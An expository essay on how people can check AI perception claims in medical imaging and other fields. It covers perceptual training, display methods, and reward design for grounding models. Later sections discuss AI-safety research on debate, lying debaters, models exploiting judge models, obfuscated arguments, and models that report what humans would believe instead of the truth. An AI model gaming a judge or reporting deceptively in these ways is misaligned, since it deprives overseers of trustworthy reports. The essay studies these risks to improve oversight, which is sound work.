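A box that can't justify an individual claim can still help sort claims by how likely they are to be true. Suppose 400 claims about pancreatic tumours have been checked. Of the 300 with boxes in the head of the pancreas, 270 proved true, and of the 100 with boxes in the tail, 60 did. From the overall record, a checker would estimate that every new claim has an 82.5% chance of being true. Using the location of the box, the checker can refine that estimate to 90% for the head and 60% for the tail, without anyone having to interpret the tissue. The same approach works for the size of the box and the type of finding.

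A breast-screening service in Birmingham collected this kind of detail for eight months, according to *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024). A program called MIA read mammograms silently alongside the usual radiologists and marked regions of interest. The team reviewed these regions and recorded each abnormality's type, size and site, the maker of the machine, and the pathology results.

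Dividing a track record too finely leaves too few checks in each group to estimate its error rate well. Five locations, three sizes and four types of finding make 60 combinations, so 600 checks average ten per combination. Ten checks without an error are still consistent with an error rate of up to 26%, and with 60 combinations a few will look bad by chance. Missed cancers are harder to sort because the model draws no box around a cancer it didn't report, so their locations have to come from the later diagnosis.

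Stored boxes also help people trace errors. In the Stockholm study of head scans, most of one system's false marks were on or near a single fold of membrane. Radiologists recognised the fold, but the coordinates alone can sometimes be enough to trace an error. If most of the false boxes from one scanner fall at the same position in the image, whatever the patient's anatomy, an engineer has good reason to inspect that scanner. The hospital has to save the box, the scanner's settings and the software version when the model produces the claim, because running an updated model on the old scan may produce a different box.

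## Teaching the checker to see what the model sees

A box around normal-looking tissue would become useful again if the checker could learn to recognise what the model detects inside it. Whether the checker can learn this depends on why the tissue looks normal to them.

Sometimes the signal is visible but nobody has learned that it matters, and training can fix that. If people can't see the signal at all, software has to make it visible first.

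Researchers can investigate which problem they have by training people on images with known answers and testing them on new ones. If the trainees' d′ rises above 0, the signal was visible all along, but if it stays at 0, either the signal is invisible or the training may have been too short. *How effective is perceptual training?* describes training people with no medical background to judge how much fat a liver contains from ultrasound images. They improved with less than an hour of training but had not reached expert level after four sessions.

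Pointers can help with this kind of learning. People who practised finding the appendix in medical images learned little from hearing only whether they were right, and more when the feedback showed where the appendix was.

### The skin around the lesion

Actinic keratoses are patches of sun-damaged skin that can turn into cancer. AI systems were already known to be much better than dermatologists at recognising the pigmented kind, and Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) investigated why in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*. They made heat maps for a network that sorts pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses, and compared its attention to the lesion and to the surrounding skin. When the network predicted actinic keratosis, a pixel of surrounding skin got 0.48 times as much attention as a pixel of lesion, compared with 0.32 times for the other diagnoses. A box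 drawn tightly around the lesion would have left out the evidence in the surrounding skin.

The heat maps didn't show what the network was using in the surrounding skin. The researchers inferred from medical knowledge that it was probably sun damage, because long exposure to the sun causes actinic keratoses, so the skin around them is always damaged too. In Springer Nature Communities' *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, three of them describe their hunch that doctors concentrate on the lesion and miss this clue.

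They tested the idea on 189 fourth-year medical students in Vienna who had no experience detecting skin cancer. After a 30-minute lecture, the students diagnosed 25 images. The lecturer then told them to look for sun damage around actinic keratoses, and they took the same test again.

| Correct diagnoses | Before the hint | After the hint |
|---|---|---|
| 6 actinic keratoses | 32.5% | 47.3% |
| All 25 images | 55.2% | 59.1% |

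The average student got about 0.89 more images right among the six keratoses and 0.98 more on the whole test, so almost all the improvement came from the keratoses. If the hint had only made students readier to answer "actinic keratosis", they should have lost points on the other 19 images, and they didn't. However, the researchers describe no group that repeated the test without the hint. Some of the gain could come from seeing the same images twice, which could also have hidden a loss on the other 19.

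The students remained well below the network, which was right on 80.3% of a larger test set. Showing people the network's answers had a bigger effect than the hint. In another part of the study, 302 people, most of them dermatologists, improved by 31.5 percentage points on actinic keratoses when they saw the network's probability for each diagnosis. But when the researchers altered the probabilities to favour a wrong diagnosis, people did worse than they had unaided. A student who has learned about sun damage can look for it whatever the network's output is, but the experiment didn't test whether such students are better at resisting wrong advice.

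It also didn't prove that the network was using sun damage, which may have been only one of several differences in the surrounding skin. The students' new skill is useful either way, because most of the correct diagnoses came from laboratory examination or long follow-up. A checker who learned from the network's answers would tend to repeat its mistakes.

### Male and female retinas

Sun damage is easy to see once someone mentions it. The differences between men's and women's retinas, which models can detect in photographs, are much less obvious. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, looked for them in four steps:

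1. They trained and tested a network on 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes.
2. They studied visualisations of what the network responded to, and wrote down 14 possible differences between the sexes.
3. They measured all 14 in 100 new photographs, and nine differed significantly.
4. They measured those nine again in another 400 photographs, with a correction for running several tests at once, and five held up.

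In men, the blood vessels were longer, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of the upper outer retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker. Four of these five findings describe the amount of blood vessel, so the five may reflect only two separate differences. Nine of the original 14 ideas failed at one step or the other, which is a good reason to test what a heat map seems to suggest before teaching it to people.

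The researchers then taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists. Before training, the doctors did no better than chance or than a group of 31 non-experts. After a brief session they improved significantly (effect size d = 2.63), so at least part of the signal had been visible to them before training.

That d, unlike the d′ used elsewhere in this discussion, compares the average gain with how much scores vary from person to person. If the scores had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, a rise from 50% to 60.5% correct would produce a d that large. The effect size therefore shows that the training worked, but not that the doctors matched the network.

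Matching it would have been a modest achievement anyway. The AUCs of the two networks below come from Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*. The last column uses the bell-curve model to convert each AUC into the share of people classified correctly, assuming half are men.

| Method | AUC | Correct |
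|---|---|---|
| Poplin's network, 1.8 million training images | 0.97 | 91% |
| Delavari's 2023 network, 3,306 training images | 0.73 | 67% |
| Named measurements, in young adults | 0.78 | 71% |

The last row is from *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, which describes earlier work by the same group. The researchers combined measurements that eye doctors already used, such as the shape of the optic disc and the paths of blood vessels. They found that women's retinas were brighter in green and blue light, which fits Delavari's finding of a darker area in men. But as Delavari and colleagues point out, they tested about 40 measurements on one set of images without correcting for the number of tests. With the usual 5% threshold, about two would appear to differ by chance alone.

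Most of what the best network detects therefore still has no name. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* calls the features elusive even after attempts to identify them with heat maps and measurements. In the 2025 study of people with diabetic eye disease, heat maps highlighted the centre of the retina in women, and the optic disc and outer blood vessels in men. This suggested that the disease might develop differently in the two sexes. However, Delavari and colleagues caution that the maps don't identify which features the networks used, so the idea still has to go through the equivalent of steps 3 and 4.

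### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess offers some evidence that a machine can teach people things no human knew. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. Each player attempted 12 or 16 puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted the same number of new ones. An answer counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's move. All four improved, by between 6 and 42 percentage points, and their combined score rose from about 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 52. However, the smallest gain was a single puzzle, and there was no control group. The researchers had also selected concepts that another AI could learn, and one grandmaster still failed to pick up one of them. The players could see every piece, so they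 were learning what mattered in a position, which is closer to the sun-damage hint than to seeing an occult tumour.

### Stretching contrast and adding colour

If a signal is too faint or outside human vision, the simplest approach is to change how the screen displays it. Suppose a CT scan records a brightness difference of 3 units between two patches of tissue, and the screen spreads 400 units over 256 shades of grey. The patches differ by about two shades, which is very hard to see. If the screen instead spreads 40 units over the same shades, they differ by about 19.

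Stretching the contrast increases the noise by the same factor as the signal. If individual pixels vary randomly by 10 units, the random variation rises from 6 shades to 64. The d′ for a single pixel is 3/10 = 0.3 before and after, so stretching can help only when the display was the obstacle. Averaging 400 pixels with independent noise is more powerful because it reduces the random variation to 10/√400 = 0.5 units, which raises d′ to 6. However, averaging can blur away anything much smaller than the patch.

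To make infrared and radar data visible, software also has to assign three of the satellite's measured wavelengths or types of radar echo to red, green and blue. Healthy plants reflect near-infrared light strongly, so forests appear red if the software shows that light as red. The checker has to trust that the instrument was calibrated and learn what the colours mean, but can practise on places they know, such as a lake or a park. Anyone with the original data can also reverse the process and recover the measured values.

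Some software generates detail that was not measured. A network that makes an image four times as wide and four times as high outputs 16 pixels for every recorded one. If the recorded value is the average of those 16, it fixes only that average, and the other 15 degrees of freedom come from what the network learned from other images. The network could draw a small tumour that was never recorded, or smooth away a real one. A checker can shrink the new image and see whether it matches the original, which would expose crude errors. But many different sharp images shrink to the same blurred one, so a match doesn't show that the added detail is real.

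The original should stay available beside any enhanced version, and a finding that appears only in detail that the enhancement generated shouldn't count as something the checker has seen.

### Measuring something with a name

Software can also turn part of a claim into a number that people understand. For a retina, it would trace the blood vessels, add up their length, and compare the total with the range in healthy men and women. The checker then reads "longer than in 80% of women" instead of judging by eye. The checker can inspect the tracing, and a second program can repeat the measurement.

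The checker has to trust the tracing, the formula and the choice of comparison group. They also need evidence that the quantity relates to the condition, since even an accurate measurement of vessel length is useless for a disease that doesn't affect vessels.

A real relationship can be too weak for judging one image. Suppose a measurement averages 0.4 standard deviations higher in men than in women. With 200 men and 200 women, the standard error of the difference is √(2/200) = 0.1 standard deviations, so the difference is four standard errors from zero and almost certainly real. But guessing one person's sex from it would be right only 58% of the time. The five retinal differences that Delavari's team verified could each be this weak and still pass the test.

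Measurement also captures only what someone has thought to measure. The gap between AUCs of 0.78 and 0.97 for retinas gives a rough idea of how much measurement can miss, though the two figures come from different groups of people.

### A second image with one thing changed

A *counterfactual image* may suggest what to measure when nobody knows. A generator alters a real image that the model has labelled "male" just enough that the model labels it "female", while keeping it realistic. The checker then compares the two images. If the blood vessels get shorter in pair after pair, researchers can form a hypothesis about vessel length and test it on real photographs.

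This method requires the most trust because the second image shows a patient who doesn't exist. The generator may change several features at once because they tend to appear together in its training images. It may also flip the model's answer with changes too small for anyone to notice. The pair of images can show only what the model responds to, so if the model detects a pneumothorax by the chest drain used to treat it, the generator might just erase the drain.

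*From radiomics to transformers in pancreatic cancer detection and prognosis* recommends adding counterfactual explanations to pancreatic cancer models, partly to strengthen doctors' trust. Such an explanation can show a scan beside a version altered to change the model's prediction. But a polished pair of images, like a box drawn around a suspected tumor, could also make a false alarm more convincing. Researchers could test for this by training doctors on such pairs and then showing them real scans from patients whose outcomes are known.

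### What REDMOD could display

REDMOD is a hard case for all of these methods, because most of its signature comes from texture in filtered versions of the scan. The simplest wavelet filter illustrates what those versions contain. It replaces each pair of neighbouring pixels with their average and half their difference, so four pixels with values of 42, 40, 37 and 35 become averages of 41 and 36 and half-differences of 1 and 1. The averages form a coarse layer and the half-differences form a fine one. This separates fine variation from the broad changes in brightness that otherwise dominate the picture. The filter adds no information, because adding each half-difference to its average and subtracting it from that average recovers the original pixels.

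A hospital could display those layers as ordinary grey images. It could also map a texture feature by calculating it in small windows across the pancreas. The map would be noisy, because an estimate from a window with 1% of the gland's pixels is about ten times as variable as one from the whole gland.

The combination of features is much harder to show. REDMOD's AUC of 0.82 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.3. If its 40 features were independent and equally useful, each would have a d′ of 1.3/√40 = 0.2, or an AUC of 0.56. A radiologist looking at a perfect map of one feature would then do barely better than guessing. Real features overlap and some are more useful than others, so the best single map might allow an AUC above 0.56, but probably still far below 0.82.

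Colouring the pancreas by its risk score would not help a radiologist interpret the evidence behind the model's flag, because the red area only shows the flag in another form. The radiologist would be relying on an instrument reading, which is reasonable in itself and which doctors do every day with thermometers.

To see cancer, the radiologist would have to tell true flags from false ones by looking at the texture itself. Researchers could test this with existing data. They could train radiologists on filtered scans from REDMOD's training set, with the later diagnosis as feedback, and then show them the scans that REDMOD flagged in its test set, without the scores. About 46 of those scans came from people who developed cancer and 81 from people who didn't. If the radiologists could separate the two groups, researchers would then need to check whether their judgements predicted cancer better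 than REDMOD's score alone. If not, the radiologists would only have learned to estimate the score by eye.

Even without that skill, a display of the texture could help a radiologist rule out some other causes. If the liver and spleen on the same scan had the same unusual grain as the pancreas, the scanner would be a likelier explanation than a tumour.

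## Whether pointers can supervise the training of superhuman perception

Developers can use a checker's verdicts to train a model to make fewer false claims. In *reinforcement learning*, a model makes several attempts at the same question, each attempt gets a score called a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Developers can reward a pointer when it overlaps a box that somebody drew beforehand, or when a judge who looks at the crop approves it. Both methods work for things that people can recognise, but they can train the model to stop reporting findings that it detects but nobody can see.

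### Rewards for matching a labelled box

Rewarding a model only for correct answers doesn't guarantee good pointers. DeepEyes, which zooms in on parts of a photograph before answering, got 89.1% of the questions right on one test, but its zooms were only 57% accurate, as Wang, Wang and colleagues report in *From Illusion to Intention* (2025). They therefore gave their own model a reward for each zoom. It depends on u, the intersection over union of the model's box and a reference box:

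reward = B × sign(u − h) + b × ⌊max(0, u − h) / s⌋

A box earns the base reward B if its overlap exceeds the threshold h and loses B if it falls short. It also earns a small bonus b for each full step s above the threshold. With made-up values of B = 1, h = 0.5 and b = s = 0.1, an overlap of 0.75 earns 1.2 and an overlap of 0.3 earns −1. A model that doesn't zoom earns 0.

Now suppose that radiologists draw the reference boxes. In one scan, the pancreas has an occult tumour in its tail and a harmless cyst in its head, and the radiologist has boxed only the cyst as suspicious. The model earns up to 1.5 for a box on the cyst but −1 for a box on the tumour, because that box doesn't overlap the reference box. It would do better to draw no box than to box the tumour.

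Drawing labelled boxes therefore requires someone who can see the finding, though not necessarily in the same image. PANDA's outlines came from contrast scans, and researchers could similarly label an occult cancer in an earlier scan once a later one shows where the tumour grew. However, the pancreas shifts between scans, and the earliest changes may have been elsewhere in the gland.

### Boxes that other models draw

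Drawing boxes by hand is slow, so developers often leave it to other models. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) describes 19,200 training examples for which Gemini-3-Flash drew the boxes after seeing the image, the question and the correct answer. The model was instructed to box only direct evidence for the answer and to leave out implied objects that were "not clearly visible". The paper reports no human check of the boxes.

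The boxes enter training in two stages. In the first, the model processes a special marker before reasoning, and training pushes the share of the marker's attention inside the boxes towards 80%. In the second, software hides the boxed regions to find which words in the model's reasoning depend on them. A correct answer earns extra reward if the model attended to the image at least about twice as strongly at those words as at the others. The first stage added 0.6 points to the average score on seven tests, and the second added 2.1. Machine-drawn boxes can evidently help when the evidence is something like a labelled angle in a diagram. But both stages use the same boxes, so if Gemini overlooks evidence, the second stage won't reveal the mistake.

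In *CoT Referring*, Dong, Figueroa and colleagues (2025) trained a model to find "the cat on the chair" by locating first the chair and then the cat. Qwen2.5-VL drew a box for each object in the training data, and GPT-4o answered yes or no to whether the box fitted. The cat's box also had to overlap the dataset's own box by more than 0.7, but the chair's box needed only GPT-4o's approval. During training, each box for an intermediate object, such as the chair, has a weight of 1, and the final object's box has a weight of n + 1, where n is the number of intermediate objects. With three intermediate objects, the boxes that only GPT-4o approved therefore carry three-sevenths of the total weight.

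An occult tumour would probably drop out of both datasets, because Gemini would omit it as not clearly visible and GPT-4o would answer no. If two models agreed on a box around one, their agreement might come from a shared error.

### What an unreliable judge teaches

A judge can make matters worse than having no judge. Suppose every training scan contains an occult tumour and a visible but harmless mark, and the model points to one or the other. The judge approves 60% of the true pointers to normal-looking tissue and 90% of the false pointers to harmless marks. If the model points to the tumour a share x of the time, its average reward is

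0.6x + 0.9(1 − x) = 0.9 − 0.3x

The reward is highest when x = 0, so training favours pointing to the harmless mark every time.

| Pointers on the tumour | Pointers approved | Approved pointers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 100% |
| 50% | 75% | 40% |
| 20% | 84% | 14% |
| 0% | 90% | 0% |

Common training methods produce this result by comparing each attempt with the average for the same scan. If half the attempts point to the tumour, the average reward is 0.75. Attempts that point to the tumour score 0.15 below that average, so they become less likely, and attempts that point to the mark become more likely. A developer would see the approval rate rise from 75% to 90% while the share of correct pointers fell from half to zero.

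An approval from this judge has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.9 = 0.67, so it is slight evidence against a pointer. A judge who approved good and bad pointers at the same rate would do less damage, because the reward wouldn't favor either kind.

Models do learn to exploit judges like this. *CapRL++* (2026) compared ways of rewarding image captions and found that one judge model favoured captions that were too short, apparently because it had learned from short ones. The paper also reports that training against a judge model can produce long passages that have little basis in the image but still score well with the judge.

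### The pixel game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that a weak judge could supervise stronger models by having two of them argue. Their experiment used single pixels, the smallest possible pointers.

Two debaters see a handwritten digit that the judge can't see. One names the true digit and the other a false one. They take turns revealing inked pixels until the judge has four or six, and the judge decides which digit fits better. The judge is a small network trained to recognise digits from random inked pixels. The debaters plan their moves by simulating thousands of continuations against that same judge. The liar can try all nine false digits on each image and wins if any succeeds.

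| Pixels | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, judge picks from all ten digits | Debate, judge picks from the two claimed digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The main result is the rise from 59.4% to 88.9%. About half of it comes from the choice of pixels, since the judge in the third column still has to choose among ten digits. The rest comes from making the liar commit to one false digit in advance.

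The successful lies were mostly about 8s and 9s, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues think this happened because debaters could reveal only inked pixels. An honest debater couldn't point to the blank spot where an 8 would have had ink. (An X-ray report has the same difficulty with "No pneumothorax".)

The judge could interpret every pixel it received. It was given the pixel's position and the fact that it contained ink, and it had learned to recognise digits. It lacked only the rest of the image. If six independent pixels each favour the true digit by 2 to 1, together they favour it by 2⁶, or 64, to 1. For a judge that can't interpret the pixels, each has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the combined ratio is also 1. The game therefore supports using pointers to make up for missing context, but it doesn't test whether they can make up for evidence the judge can't interpret.

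Irving and colleagues mention a related limit. Debate works only if the revealed evidence can't be a lie, and arguing over a coin flip is useless if nobody reveals the coin. With an occult tumour, a debater can reveal the right patch of pancreas and the judge still learns nothing from it.

### Judges that never see the image

Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, tested a judge that could not see the images. Pairs of vision-language models debated questions on which they disagreed, and a text-only model chose an answer after reading their arguments and their descriptions of the image. The weakest debater had been right on 30.7% of its disputed questions, and the judge was right on 59.3% of them. For the strongest debater, the figures were 55.0% and 60.5%. Training on the judge's reasoning raised one model's average score from 45.3% to 52.1% and another's from 63.2%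 to 67.5%, on tests not used in the training.

So a blind judge can improve models that see. But some of the questions were about mathematics or college subjects, and the judge was a reasoning model more than four times the size of the debaters. It probably caught many mistakes in logic, and contradictions between a debater's arguments and its own description. Adhikari and Lapata warn that an eloquent model with a false description can still mislead the judge. A finding that both debaters miss also never reaches the judge, because they don't disagree about it.

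People may gain less from reading arguments. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked people without specialist knowledge to judge answers from GPT-4, which they knew was usually right. Showing them arguments for both answers helped when GPT-4 was wrong but gave no overall advantage. The researchers also reanalysed a 2022 experiment with more promising results and concluded that people had probably done well there partly because they knew things the model didn't. A radiologist has no such advantage in perceiving an occult tumour.

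Liu, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *See First, Answer Later*, used a blind model to supply the reward itself. The model in training writes down the visual evidence for a question, and a text-only "blind reader" tries to answer from that description. The reward is

reward = s × h × γ

Here, s is 1 if the blind reader answers correctly and 0 if not, h is 0 if the description gives the answer away, and γ drops below 1 if the text is repetitive. The researchers report better results on visually demanding tests.

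Calculating s requires the correct answer, so for an occult cancer somebody must already know the diagnosis. The blind reader also can't tell whether a description is true, so a model that has correctly detected cancer could earn the full reward by describing an irregular mass that isn't there. That might be its easiest option, because nobody has words for the texture it detected.

Removing the image from a judge that normally sees it gives some idea of how much the judge relies on wording. When *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) replaced images with blanks, d′ fell in 40 of 44 judge-condition combinations. A judge given a crop it cannot read is in much the same position as one given a blank image.

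### Breaking a claim into parts a person can read

Irving and colleagues also played their game with people, using photographs of cats and dogs. The honest debater might say that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The liar replies that the green is a blade of grass, and the honest debater points out that grass would continue above or below the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about one pixel, which a debater can reveal. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, though they ran no formal experiment.

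Two debaters can split a disputed claim until the judge can interpret one part of it. Suppose a model counts 512 ships in a satellite image with 1,024 tiles. It has to give a count for each half of the image, and an opponent picks a half where the count is wrong. They then split that half in the same way. After ten splits they are arguing about one tile, and anyone who can recognise a ship can settle the dispute.

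Splitting an image into tiles doesn't work when the evidence is a slight difference across the whole image. If the whole image has a d′ of 3.2 and is split into 1,024 equally informative tiles with independent noise, each tile has a d′ of only 3.2/√1,024 = 0.1. A judge looking at one tile would be right about 52% of the time.

Debaters could still settle what the measurements are. They could narrow a dispute about the average brightness of a pancreas to a single pixel, whose value anyone can read from the file. No pixel can show that this average indicates cancer, but researchers can test that general claim on many patients with known outcomes. The judge doesn't have to decide it for each scan.

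A long chain of measurements can also hide errors. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes the *obfuscated arguments* problem, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano identified in 2020. The dishonest side makes an argument too long and complicated for the honest side to rebut briefly. Supervision also seems to get harder as the supervised model becomes more capable. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a study of four oversight games found that debate worked best for a given gap in skill, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised model grew stronger.

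### Learning from the cases people can label

Another approach is to train a model on findings that people can see and hope that it generalises to findings they can't. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea, which they called *weak-to-strong generalisation*, in 2023. In one experiment, they trained a stronger model on labels from an old image classifier that got 56.6% of photographs right. The stronger model got 64.2% right, compared with 74.9% when it was trained on correct labels. It therefore closed about 42% of the gap between the old classifier's accuracy and its own accuracy with correct labels.

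A student model can outperform its teacher most easily when the teacher's errors are random. If radiologists mislabel 20% of scans at random, four out of five scans with the same signs still have the correct label, so a model with enough examples can learn the right rule. But radiologists call nearly every occult cancer normal, and more data with those labels only strengthens the model's prediction that such scans are normal.

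Leaving those scans out of the training avoids teaching the model something false. The model might then learn what early tumours look like from visible ones, if early tumours cause the same changes to a lesser degree. Researchers can't assume that they do, but can test it against later diagnoses.

The same problem affects models that act as teachers. *VCap* (2026) applies weak-to-strong training to captions. A fixed model compares each caption with the image and scores its correctness, completeness and writing from 0 to 10, but it can't recognise a true description of something it can't perceive.

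### Reporting what a person would believe

A model may detect a cancer and still not report it. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called the task of getting a model to report what it knows *eliciting latent knowledge*. In their example, a thief takes a diamond from a vault and puts a picture of it in front of the security camera. One model reports that the diamond is gone. Another predicts what a person watching the footage would believe, and reports that the diamond is safe. During training, if people's labels are always correct, both models give the same answers and earn the same reward.

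On scans, the second kind of model would report what a radiologist would conclude. It would do well on visible tumours but call every scan with an occult tumour normal. If radiologists also label the occult cases, it would even score higher than the honest model.

One solution is to include cases where the correct answer is known from another source, such as a later diagnosis. The two models then give different answers, and only the honest one is right. But a model could instead learn to predict what the medical records will contain, for example by recognising patients whom doctors are likely to investigate. A diagnosis also doesn't show whether a pointer is correct. A model could correctly report cancer but put its box wherever a radiologist would expect one, such as the head of the pancreas.

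Christiano, Cotra and Xu were looking for a method that works even in the worst case, so their argument shows what could happen, not what usually does. If a model already represents the tumour, reporting it might be easier than predicting what a radiologist would think. Telling whether a model is reporting the tumour or predicting the radiologist's opinion still requires cases where the radiologist is wrong.

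### Rewarding outcomes

Training on outcomes can reward a correct claim that no judge could approve, but outcomes are slow to arrive and cancers are rare. The training run by Wang and colleagues had 80 rounds of 64 questions, or 5,120 in total. If half of those questions had to concern people with a hidden pancreatic cancer, and the prevalence were 1%, researchers would need scans and three years of follow-up for 256,000 people.

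Hospital archives reduce the delay, because for old scans the three years have already passed. REDMOD's developers trained it on such scans, but only 156 of them came from patients later diagnosed with cancer. Archives can't provide outcomes for scans from a new scanner, and they rarely record where in a normal-looking organ the cancer began.

A model's answers may also improve without its perception improving. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) trained a small model on geometry problems, with rewards for correct answers. Training with the diagrams raised its accuracy by 23.8 percentage points on a test that included diagrams. Training without them raised it by 13.7 points on the same test, more than half as much. The model had presumably learned to make better use of what it could already see. A hospital that saw its model improve after outcome training could mistake this kind of gain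 for new perception.

A developer can check for new perception by training a second copy of the model without the images, as in this experiment. Only the difference between the two copies could reflect new perception.

### When grounding can reach past human perception

Pointers can help train a model to see more than people do if something other than looking sometimes decides whether they are right. The judge who approved 60% of true pointers and 90% of false ones shows how often that has to happen. Suppose developers biopsy a random share k of the cited regions and use the result in place of the judge's verdict, with a reward of 1 for a tumour and 0 for none. If the biopsies make no errors, true pointers earn more when

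0.6(1 − k) + k > 0.9(1 − k)

which requires k to be above 23%. With biopsies for only 1%, a pointer that fails would have to cost the model about 29 points, compared with the 1 point it gets for an approval. If the needle misses one real tumour in five, the penalty has to rise to about 36, because true pointers sometimes incur it too.

Removing the judge's vote on regions that the judge can't read takes far fewer resources. True pointers then earn more reward than false ones whenever k is above zero, although learning is slow when k is small. Developers therefore need to measure the judge's d′ on each kind of finding and count approval toward the reward only where d′ is clearly above zero.

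The outcome also has to confirm the location the model points to. A needle biopsy, an excavated trench or a later scan can do that, and so can a planted signal if it resembles the real thing. Developers should check outcomes for a random sample of the cases where people see nothing, because results from visible tumours might not apply to those cases. They should also keep some outcomes out of training, to test whether the model has learned to find the condition or only to satisfy the reward.

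These conditions are easier to meet on land than in the body. A team could visit a quarter of the desert coordinates a model gives within a season and use the results in the next round of training. For the pancreas, progress depends on archives and on later scans that show where each tumour grew.
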